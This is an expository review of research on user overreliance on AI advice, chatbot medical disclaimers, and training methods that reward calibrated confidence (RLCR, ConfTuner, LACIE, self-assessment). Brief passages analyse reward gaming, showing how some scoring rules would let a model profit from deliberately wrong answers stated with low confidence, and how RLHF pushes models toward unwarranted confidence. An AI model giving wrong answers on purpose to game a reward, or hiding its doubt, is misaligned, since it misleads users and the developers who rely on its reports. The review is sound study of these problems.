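Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, measured reliance directly. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and two photographs of jars of chickpeas or jellybeans to estimate. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong. Each participant saw one of four versions:

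- the plain advice;
- the advice with a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information";
- the advice with words highlighted if the model had given them a low probability;
- an explanation that pointed to an answer without stating it.

The researchers analyzed only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. The table gives the results for the logic questions. The ratio in the last column is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means that people could not tell right advice from wrong. An asterisk marks a significant difference from plain advice.

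| Version | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 1.62* |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 38%* | 48% | 1.35 |
| Answer withheld | 37%* | 42% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and withheld answers reduced overreliance the most, but people also appeared to reject more correct advice. If the averages are taken at face value, highlighting reduced errors by 18 percentage points when the advice was wrong and increased them by 14 points when it was right. Highlighting would cause more errors than it prevented if the advice was right in more than about 56% of disagreements. For withheld answers, the break-even point is about 70%.

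The disclaimer was the only version that significantly improved appropriate reliance, but the evidence is weak. That improvement was barely significant (p = 0.04). Overreliance and underreliance also fell, but the fall in overreliance was borderline (p = 0.05) and the fall in underreliance could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

People's final answers were also no more accurate with the disclaimer than with plain advice. Participants had answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly on their own, so many of those who followed wrong advice were replacing one wrong answer with another. Bo and colleagues count this as overreliance, even though it does not change the accuracy score.

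The disclaimer did not produce a similar gain on the jars. The researchers tried several definitions of reliance there, because people could move part of the way toward the AI's estimate. When reliance was defined as moving more than halfway, the disclaimer lowered it from 61% to 53% for unhelpful advice and from 80% to 74% for helpful advice, but neither change was significant. Withholding the final number reduced the share of people who moved toward a helpful estimate at all from 91% to 67%, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves.

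The difference may be because people could check the logic advice against the question but had no way to count hidden jellybeans. A reminder to verify may help when users are able to do so. But the group with the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as the group without it, so there is little sign that they checked more thoroughly.

People were probably more careful in both tasks than in everyday use, because they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They also saw the disclaimer only four times. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that appears constantly, and suggest that fixed disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users.

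### How often chatbots add medical disclaimers

Besides the notice in the interface, a chatbot can include a general warning in its answer, such as "I am not a doctor". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted these warnings in the answers of models released from 2022 to 2025. They asked every model the same 500 medical questions, three times each. The questions were based on common web searches, with 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication safety, mental health and test results.

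An answer counted only if the model stated that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count. By this definition, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell steeply:

| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 81% of its answers about mental health but in almost none of its answers about medication. The yearly averages also combine companies with very different rates. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57% of its answers, while GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, from 2025, never did.

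Sharma and colleagues also had models interpret 1,500 medical images, and they report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure appears to be a mistake, because their separate results for the four 2025 models average about 10%. The average is that high because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers with 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. The disclaimer rate for images did fall, but by much less than reported.

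Models that interpreted the images more accurately tended to include fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This does not show that better accuracy caused the decline, since newer models differ in many other ways. The researchers tested the models outside the companies' apps, so the counts leave out any fixed notice the apps display.

Later counts that used a broader definition found far more warnings. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% contained neither a disclaimer nor such advice. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier count, clearly told the user to see a professional in 89% of its answers.

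All four models also gave stronger advice to see a professional when the symptoms were more urgent. Unlike a fixed disclaimer, this advice could give users some information about how serious the symptoms might be, but not about whether the model's answer was right.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also counted advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. In tests from November 2025, ten models included a disclaimer in 83% of their answers to written questions about back pain but in only 28% of their answers about cases with scans. Users needed the warnings more in the cases with scans, because the models were much worse at reading scans than at answering written questions. Only five cases had scans, which is too few for a reliable rate.

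*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, November 2026) has the largest count, and it counted the two kinds of statement separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% of the answers recommended a professional, and 11% stated that the model was not qualified to give medical advice. The first figure may be somewhat high, because the model that labeled the answers found such recommendations more often in a sample than human reviewers did (85%, compared with 74%).

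Each case came in three versions, written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Models stated they were not qualified in 14% of answers to caregivers and patients and 6% of those to clinicians. The rate varied far more by model, with 21 models below 2% and Qwen 3.5 Plus at 91%.

Flathers and colleagues found no clear pattern across generations of models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro included the statement in about 60% of its answers to caregivers and patients, and the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash in 1% or less. xAI's Grok 4.6 included it in about 40%, whereas Grok 3 never did in the 2025 count. That count used different questions, so the two Grok rates do not prove an increase, but the Grok 4.6 rate shows that disclaimers have not disappeared from all recent models.

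### Whether the same warning on every answer can help

The argument for general warnings is that some people trust chatbots too much before they have read any answers. The health experiment supports this, since the people who knew least about LLMs trusted them most. A warning might lead such a person to take a medical question elsewhere, even if they can't tell which of the chatbot's answers are wrong. Whether this leads to a better outcome depends on where they go instead, and the experiment's description of web search included Reddit and YouTube as well as official health sites.

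Critics of general warnings can point out that most people already know AI can make mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, in which 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% thought it never did. Respondents disliked reminders that AI can be wrong and preferred prompts to check the results, though some wanted to know how to check them. Kelley and colleagues advise against repeating vague warnings, except perhaps for new users. But the survey measured which messages people liked, so a warning they disliked might still work.

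A warning on every answer gives users no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so it may do no better than hedges placed at random. Results on the logic questions suggest that a warning can do better when people can judge the advice for themselves, but this did not hold for the jars.

In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures they cover. In one of the reviewed experiments, medical students were about as likely to follow ChatGPT's diagnostic advice with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it.

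Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in warnings about particular weaknesses. In another experiment they reviewed, people relied on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task after reading descriptions of where the system tended to fail. Such a warning covers a type of question, so it is less precise than an accurate hedge on a single answer, but users can still learn from it where to concentrate their checking. Developers must know where the model fails to write such a warning, and must test again when a new model replaces it.

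## Training models with rewards for accurate confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence in each answer accurately, instead of attaching the same warning to every answer. The usual way of scoring answers during training discourages this, because a response of "I don't know" earns no credit.

### Why ordinary scoring favors guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For questions with checkable answers, the usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* on average, which is higher than the 0 for "I don't know" even when *p* is 1%.

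Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that scoring that favors guessing over leaving an answer blank is a main reason models still state falsehoods confidently after training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under the usual scoring a guess is worth slightly more than a blank. Human raters' preference for confident answers may also contribute to the problem.

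Most public tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and an admission of ignorance may still score lower than an answer with some made-up facts. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 20 and scores 80. The other guesses on those 20, gets five right and scores 85, so it looks like the better model even though it gave 15 wrong answers.

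The remedy they propose is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 for "I don't know". The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose an average of 1 point by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Kalai and colleagues want the established tests to adopt such penalties. If only a few specialized tests did so, a model that admitted ignorance would still look worse on all the others.

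A threshold only determines whether a model gives an answer or withholds it, so a user who receives an answer does not learn whether the model was 91% or 99% sure of it.

### A reward for stating the right confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state a confidence with every answer, and they reward both. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A right answer earns one point, and every answer loses its Brier score, the squared gap between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome *c* (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

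reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

A right answer at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, averaging over the two outcomes gives

expected reward = *p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The stated confidence *q* appears only in the final term, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. A model therefore earns the most on average, *p*², by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, stating 90% earns an average of 0.09 − 0.36, or −0.27, while stating 30% earns 0.09.

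The reward also favors the answer most likely to be right. Because *p*² rises with *p*, an answer with a 50% chance of being right can earn 0.25, compared with 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns nothing. A reward for calibration alone would give that answer a perfect score, a weakness that Damani and colleagues point out in earlier methods.

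RLCR aims to make a model state low confidence when it is guessing. It does not teach the model to say "I don't know", because a guess with a stated confidence of 30% still receives a positive reward on average.

### When a calibration reward would cost accuracy

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules, and some of the others would encourage wrong answers. Damani and colleagues consider any reward of the form λ*c* − *S*(*q*, *c*), where λ is the number of points for a right answer and *S* is the penalty for an inaccurate confidence. They prove that the likeliest answer is always the best choice only if

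*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0) ≤ λ for every *p* from 0 to 1

The left side is the extra penalty a model receives if an answer it gave a confidence of *p* turns out right instead of wrong. This penalty is largest when *p* is close to zero, because the model has then rated a right answer as almost certainly wrong. The points for a right answer have to make up for it. With the Brier score, the extra penalty is (1 − *p*)² − *p*², or 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so one point for a right answer is enough.

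The logarithmic score does not meet this condition. Its penalty is −ln(*q*) for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so the difference between the two grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Suppose a model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. Giving that answer with 50% confidence would earn an average of 0.5 − ln(2), or about −0.19, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. A larger λ would fix this case, but for any fixed λ, answers with a low enough chance of being right would still earn less on average than a deliberate error.

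### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The proof describes a model that has fully learned to maximize its reward, which real training may not achieve. Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs the model needed, so it would often have good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and a confidence level.

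The unfamiliar tasks below are six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: right | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: right | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
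| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training with RLCR made the model nearly as accurate, and its stated confidence was far better calibrated and far better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

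That comparison somewhat favors RLCR, because the model trained with the ordinary reward was never trained to state its confidence. To get a confidence estimate, the researchers added an unfinished sentence about confidence to its output and had the model complete it. The third row is a harder test, because it uses a second model trained specifically to predict which answers were right. This approach came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but did worse on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two models.

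The RLCR-trained model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks. When asked the same question several times, the model sometimes expressed high confidence in contradictory answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Telling the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. When the RLCR model skipped the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the ordinary model's.

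Training on mathematics led to a worse tradeoff. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR reduced calibration error from the ordinary model's 0.49 to 0.25, but it also reduced accuracy from 52.5% to 50.9%. A version first trained on 500 sample analyses written by a larger model had a calibration error of 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the model with no further training.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that the loss of accuracy can be larger. They trained three small models on mathematics with each kind of reward. On familiar problems, switching from the ordinary reward to RLCR lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 66.6% to 66.0% for Qwen3-8B, and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model. The best possible policy under the RLCR reward loses no accuracy, but the models did not learn it.

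RLCR improved Qwen2.5-7B's calibration on unfamiliar tasks much more than its discrimination. The model's calibration error was 0.50 with the ordinary reward and 0.20 with RLCR, but its AUROC with RLCR was only 0.54.

### Three variations on the method

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids reinforcement learning. Before a model writes "Confidence: 80%", it computes a probability for every figure from 0 to 100. ConfTuner calculates the Brier penalty for each figure, averages the penalties, weighted by the model's probabilities, and adjusts the model to lower that average. Each training example therefore affects the probabilities of all the figures, including those the model did not write.

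After training on HotpotQA, a Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on that dataset and from an average of 0.23 to 0.13 on four unfamiliar datasets. A Qwen model improved less, from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA and from 0.31 to 0.25 on the others.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) began with the penalties that Kalai and colleagues had proposed. They gave Qwen3-4B a random threshold with each problem, but the model did not learn to follow the threshold. It declined to answer about as often at every threshold, and too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

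They then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards, withholding any answer whose confidence fell below it. When they rescaled the penalties and averaged them over all thresholds from 0 to 1, they got the same reward that Damani and colleagues use. Their main addition is to use the confidence with an adjustable threshold, so a developer can make the system more or less cautious without retraining it.

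RL-ARC trains a model to state separate confidences for its answer and its reasoning. The model loses points for any gap between the two when its answer is right, and for confidence in its reasoning when its answer is wrong. On unfamiliar tasks, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 0.17 with RL-ARC and 0.22 with RLCR. Its AUROC was also higher with RL-ARC (0.69 versus 0.66), and its accuracy was about the same.

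With these extra penalties, stating the true probability no longer maximizes the reward. If each penalty had a weight of 1, for example, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 50% chance of being right would be 40%. This downward shift may be part of why RL-ARC works, since it counteracts the overconfidence that remains after training. But a model that fully learned to maximize the reward would be underconfident.

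### Training a model to say whether it can solve a problem

All these methods produce a confidence estimate along with an answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) instead train models to decide before answering whether to attempt a problem or pass it to a stronger model. This decision is a yes-or-no forecast of whether the model can solve the problem.

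The training labels came from each model's five attempts at every problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right. A multiple-choice science question, where a lucky guess is more likely, counted as solvable only if at least three were right.

These labels can go out of date during training because the same network judges the problems and solves them. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems, and researchers train it to say "I can" to those 70. If the training damages its mathematics and it can now solve only 10 of them, its statements will still match the original labels, but 60 of its "I can" statements will be false. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behavior and that behavior changed. Yang and colleagues therefore had each model attempt the problems again after training and compared its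 statements with the new results.

They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. In one version of the fine-tuning, the examples contained only the labels. A second version added explanations written by the model itself, and a third added explanations written by a stronger model. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. The F1 score combines how well a model identifies the problems it can solve and those it can't. A perfect score is 1, and a model that answers "I can" to every problem scores below 0.5. "Ability kept" is accuracy on the problems after training as a share of accuracy before it.

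| Training | Math: F1 | Math: ability kept | Science: F1 | Science: ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, labels only | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Fine-tuning, own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Fine-tuning, stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Fine-tuning on labels alone left the six models tested with an average of 34% of their ability to solve problems in mathematics and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved essentially all of it. Its advantage in self-assessment was clear in mathematics but smaller in science, where fine-tuning with explanations did as well for Qwen3-4B and slightly better for Qwen3-14B.

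The loss of ability does not fully explain fine-tuning's weaker results in mathematics. The researchers also tried several gentler versions, such as mixing ordinary problem solving into the training. These kept at least 97% of Qwen3-4B's ability, but their F1 scores were between 0.62 and 0.75, while reinforcement learning scored 0.85 in the same comparison.

Fine-tuned models could estimate their overall success rate accurately while misjudging which problems they could solve. One version of Qwen3-4B predicted that it could solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its decisions about individual problems were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

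Some of this skill carried over to Python programming, which the training did not cover. Before training, Qwen3-4B predicted that it could solve all 722 programming problems, and its F1 score was 0.41. After reinforcement learning on science questions, its score rose to 0.63.

The trained models also seem to have learned something specifically about themselves. Their decisions on the programming problems matched their own results better than they matched the results of OLMoE, another small model. Blandfort and Pawar found no such self-knowledge in models without special training, but they compared each model with the combined results of several others, which is a harder test than comparing it with one.

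For the mathematics problems, "I can solve this" is a weak claim because the training labels a problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts is right. If a model gets a problem right 30% of the time, the chance of this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The training would therefore usually label that problem as solvable, although a user who asked once would probably get a wrong answer.

A model's ability to predict which problems it can solve still has a practical use that requires nothing from the user. In one test, Qwen3-4B answered the mathematics problems it predicted it could solve and sent the rest to a much larger model. Combined accuracy was 80%, compared with 72% when the same number of problems went to the larger model at random. The small model alone scored 69%, and the large model alone scored 86%.

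### What developers ask of their models

The largest AI companies also have written guidelines for how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's main document is its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce harm from a model's mistakes. If an instruction is beyond the model's abilities, the model should say so explicitly and then follow the remaining instructions.

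According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the spec classed "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest kind of rule, and put "Do not lie" one level higher. Context alone can override a guideline, but only an explicit instruction can override the stronger rule. A request for a one-line answer might therefore be enough for a model to leave out a hedge.

In August 2026, OpenAI added a section to the Model Spec called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The same notes describe a March 2026 update that made ChatGPT's default model use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". These aims are compatible if the model drops only uninformative caveats, but the notes include no measurements of whether it does.

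Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, asks them to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

These documents describe goals. OpenAI writes in the Model Spec that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### How well commercial models state their confidence

Wu and colleagues asked several commercial models to state their confidence on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that Tao and colleagues also used. The table includes their own small model, trained only on mathematics. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that does not depend on how researchers group the answers. The last column shows how often each model would make the right decision if it gave answers with at least 50% confidence and withheld the rest.

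| Model | Right answers | AUROC | Calibration error | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 31% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 66% |
| Grok-4 | 49% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for calibration | 6% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 54% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly, but its confidence was the least informative. GPT-5's confidence was the most informative, with an AUROC much higher than the 0.72 that Tao and colleagues measured for GPT-5 on the same set. The two teams worded their requests differently, which may explain some of the difference.

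Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but it was too high for the 50% cutoff to work. Withholding every answer would have been the right decision 69% of the time, slightly more often than following its stated confidence. A higher cutoff might have corrected this.

The calibration error of Wu and colleagues' small model matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's but is well above Grok-4's, though they describe it as comparable to both. An error of 46 points is also poor for a model that is right only 6% of the time, because nearly all of it must be overconfidence. Withholding every answer would have been the right choice 94% of the time, while following the model's confidence was right 54% of the time.

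The training worked much better on mathematics, the subject it covered. On 100 very hard problems, the same model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.72 before training and 0.71 for GPT-5. GPT-5 still solved more of the problems, 68% compared with the small model's 40%.

The commercial models in this comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may state their confidence more or less accurately. The frontier model that greatly overestimated how many open conjectures it could settle shows that strong mathematical ability does not by itself make a model's confidence accurate.

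### Tasks without checkable answers

All these training methods depend on a program that can mark answers right or wrong. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers, because errors in marking can make training unstable. Many requests to chatbots, such as those for a biography, legal advice or a plan for a difficult conversation, have no numerical answer to mark.

Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, but acknowledge that considering how many errors it has would be more natural. A single confidence level for a whole biography would also be of little use, because if one date among 50 facts is doubtful, the model could honestly state low confidence and the reader would not know which fact to check.

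Wu and colleagues trained a model to rate its confidence in each step of a mathematical solution. They had no labels for the steps, so they treated the lowest rating as the confidence for the whole solution and rewarded the model when that confidence was accurate. The ratings separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79, up from 0.62 before training. But the training needed a final answer that a program could check, and the researchers relied on GPT-5 to judge whether the steps were right.

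A language model could grade open-ended answers during training, but the trained model would learn to predict whether the grader will accept an answer. If the grader often accepted a plausible falsehood, the trained model would be rewarded for stating it with high confidence. Simple grading programs have a milder form of this problem. A program that looks for an exact match with "United States" would reject "USA", so a well-trained model would lower its confidence to allow for the chance that its wording doesn't match.

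### From accurate confidence to users' decisions

None of the experiments described here showed the trained models' confidence to users. *ConfTuner* illustrates the benefit with a drawing of a hypothetical doctor who chooses a safer treatment because the model expresses doubt.

Experiments with other models give reasons for caution. The reasonably well-targeted percentages in Villavicencio and colleagues' study did not improve people's decisions. Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct for miscalibrated confidence, but the AI's bias in that study stayed constant, whereas the trained models' calibration varies by subject. The Llama model trained with ConfTuner had a calibration error of 0.04 on trivia and 0.20 on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A user who learned from trivia to take its figures literally would trust them too much or too little on the other questions.

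The rewards also don't depend on how a reader interprets the confidence. A model that writes "85%" on answers that are right 85% of the time earns the highest reward it can for those answers, even if a reader thinks the figure means the model has already checked them.

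## Training models on how listeners respond

Some training methods, unlike calibration rewards, depend on how a listener responds to a model's answers. The most widely used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), seems to have made models less willing to express doubt. Two experimental methods from 2024 use listeners' responses to try to correct this.

### Raters' preference for answers without hedges

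In RLHF, people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to avoid whatever the raters disliked, even if it was useful.

*Relying on the Unreliable* tested nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models between June and November 2023 on 284 multiple-choice exam questions. With an ordinary prompt, only about 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for an explanation, a level of certainty or both, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for those that expressed doubt and 25% expected from guessing.

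A model that rarely hedges sounds sure of nearly everything, because people treat plain answers much like confident ones. In the paper's trivia game, people relied on plain answers such as "The answer is..." nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers stated with certainty.

To find the cause, the researchers compared models before and after RLHF. The GPT-3 and Llama 2 base models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and the RLHF versions did the opposite. In four collections of preference data, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Confident wording was also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters were penalizing doubt more than rewarding confidence.

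The difference in the data is small, but a reward model trained on those collections penalized hedges heavily. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. It scored only the openings of replies, such as "I think it's", so complete answers might have scored differently.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested complete answers on five reward models, including the same one and several of the best available. All five scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. Adding the hedge to right answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. Similarly, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models scored a response higher when it came with a high numerical confidence rating, whether raters had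 originally chosen or rejected it.

The 2023 error rates are out of date, and Rathi and colleagues measured a much lower rate for GPT-4o. But the bias in reward models remains, and GPT-5's wording was still uninformative in Tao and colleagues' tests.

### How LACIE builds its training examples

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, also train a model on pairs of answers, but they change what makes one answer better. An answer wins if its wording leads a listener to accept it when it is right or reject it when it is wrong. The method works as follows:

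1. A *speaker* model, Mistral-7B, writes ten replies to a trivia question. Its instructions ask for a sentence or two that reflect its confidence.
2. A follow-up prompt extracts the short answer from each reply, and a program checks it against the accepted answers.
3. A *listener* model reads each reply with the answer blanked out and gives a probability of accepting it. Its instructions are to pretend it knows nothing about the world and judge only the phrasing. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
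4. The researchers pair up replies to the same question and mark which of each pair is better.
5. They fine-tune the speaker with *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, without a separate reward model.

The researchers blank out the answer because the listener otherwise tended to accept answers that it would have given itself.

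One of the paper's test questions is which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from the Coolio song "Gangsta's Paradise". The answer is *Dangerous Minds*. The replies and probabilities below are invented to show how the ranking works.

| Reply | Correct? | Listener's probability | Decision | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "It's *Dangerous Minds*, where she plays a teacher." | Yes | 0.85 | Accept | Best |
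| B. "I'm not sure. Maybe *Batman Returns*?" | No | 0.20 | Reject | Best |
| C. "I don't really know, but *Dangerous Minds*?" | Yes | 0.30 | Reject | Middle |
| D. "It's definitely *Scarface*." | No | 0.90 | Accept | Worst |

The four replies form six pairs. A and B tie, so the speaker learns nothing from that pair. In the other five, A and B each rank above C and D, and C ranks above D. This ranking is deliberately cautious, since it places a confident error below a right answer that the listener rejects. The full training set had 13,785 pairs, split equally among these five kinds.

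Preferring B to C favors a doubtful wrong answer over a doubtful right one, so a speaker could in theory earn the top rank by giving wrong answers on purpose and sounding unsure. Damani and colleagues pointed out the same weakness in rewards for calibration alone. The models trained here do not seem to have given wrong answers on purpose, since they were about as accurate as before on the questions they answered.

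### Results with a model as the listener

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested three speakers on 1,000 new trivia questions, with the same Mistral-7B listener. The scores in the table measure how well the listener's probability of accepting an answer matched whether the answer was right. For comparison, the researchers trained speakers to prefer right answers without considering the listener.

| Speaker | AUROC: original | AUROC: trained on correctness only | AUROC: LACIE | ECE: original | ECE: LACIE |
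|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

On average, LACIE raised AUROC by 20.7 points and lowered calibration error by 7.8 points. Its AUROC was also 13.3 points higher than with training on correctness alone, so including the listener made a large difference. For the chat versions of these models, which are closer to what people use, AUROC rose less (12.7 points on average), but calibration error fell more (10.3 points).

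LACIE also made the models decline to answer more often, although the training data contained no such replies. Mistral-7B gave no answer to 0.8% of questions before training and 25% afterwards. The original model had been right on about a third of the questions that the trained one declined. Training therefore removed about 17 wrong answers and 8 right ones per 100 questions. The researchers left these non-answers out of the calibration error but apparently not out of the AUROC, so the non-answers may account for part of the rise in AUROC.

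### Results with human listeners

Five people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then took the listener's place. They judged answers that the original and trained versions of Mistral-7B gave to 100 trivia questions, as if the answers came from a teammate. The researchers told them not to look anything up and removed cases where the person already knew the answer, which left 79 replies from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

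| Outcome | Original model | Trained with LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Right answers rejected | 6 of 37 (16%) | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| Share of accepted answers that were right | 49% | 64% |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant drop, and rejected only one more right answer. Overreliance therefore fell with almost no increase in underreliance, which would not be expected if the hedges were placed at random.

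However, the test covered only one small model, and the result depends on how only five people read its replies. Some of the trained model's replies may have contained no answer, such as "I don't know", and rejecting those takes no skill. People also had no further task after rejecting an answer, so the test does not show whether they would have found a better one.

### Scoring a long answer by what readers can predict from it

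LACIE evaluates each reply as a whole, which suits a one-line trivia answer but not a page of separate claims. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a long answer by whether it helps a reader forecast the answer to a related question. For example, when doctors read a case report and conclude that a diagnosis is 60% likely, they should be right 60% of the time.

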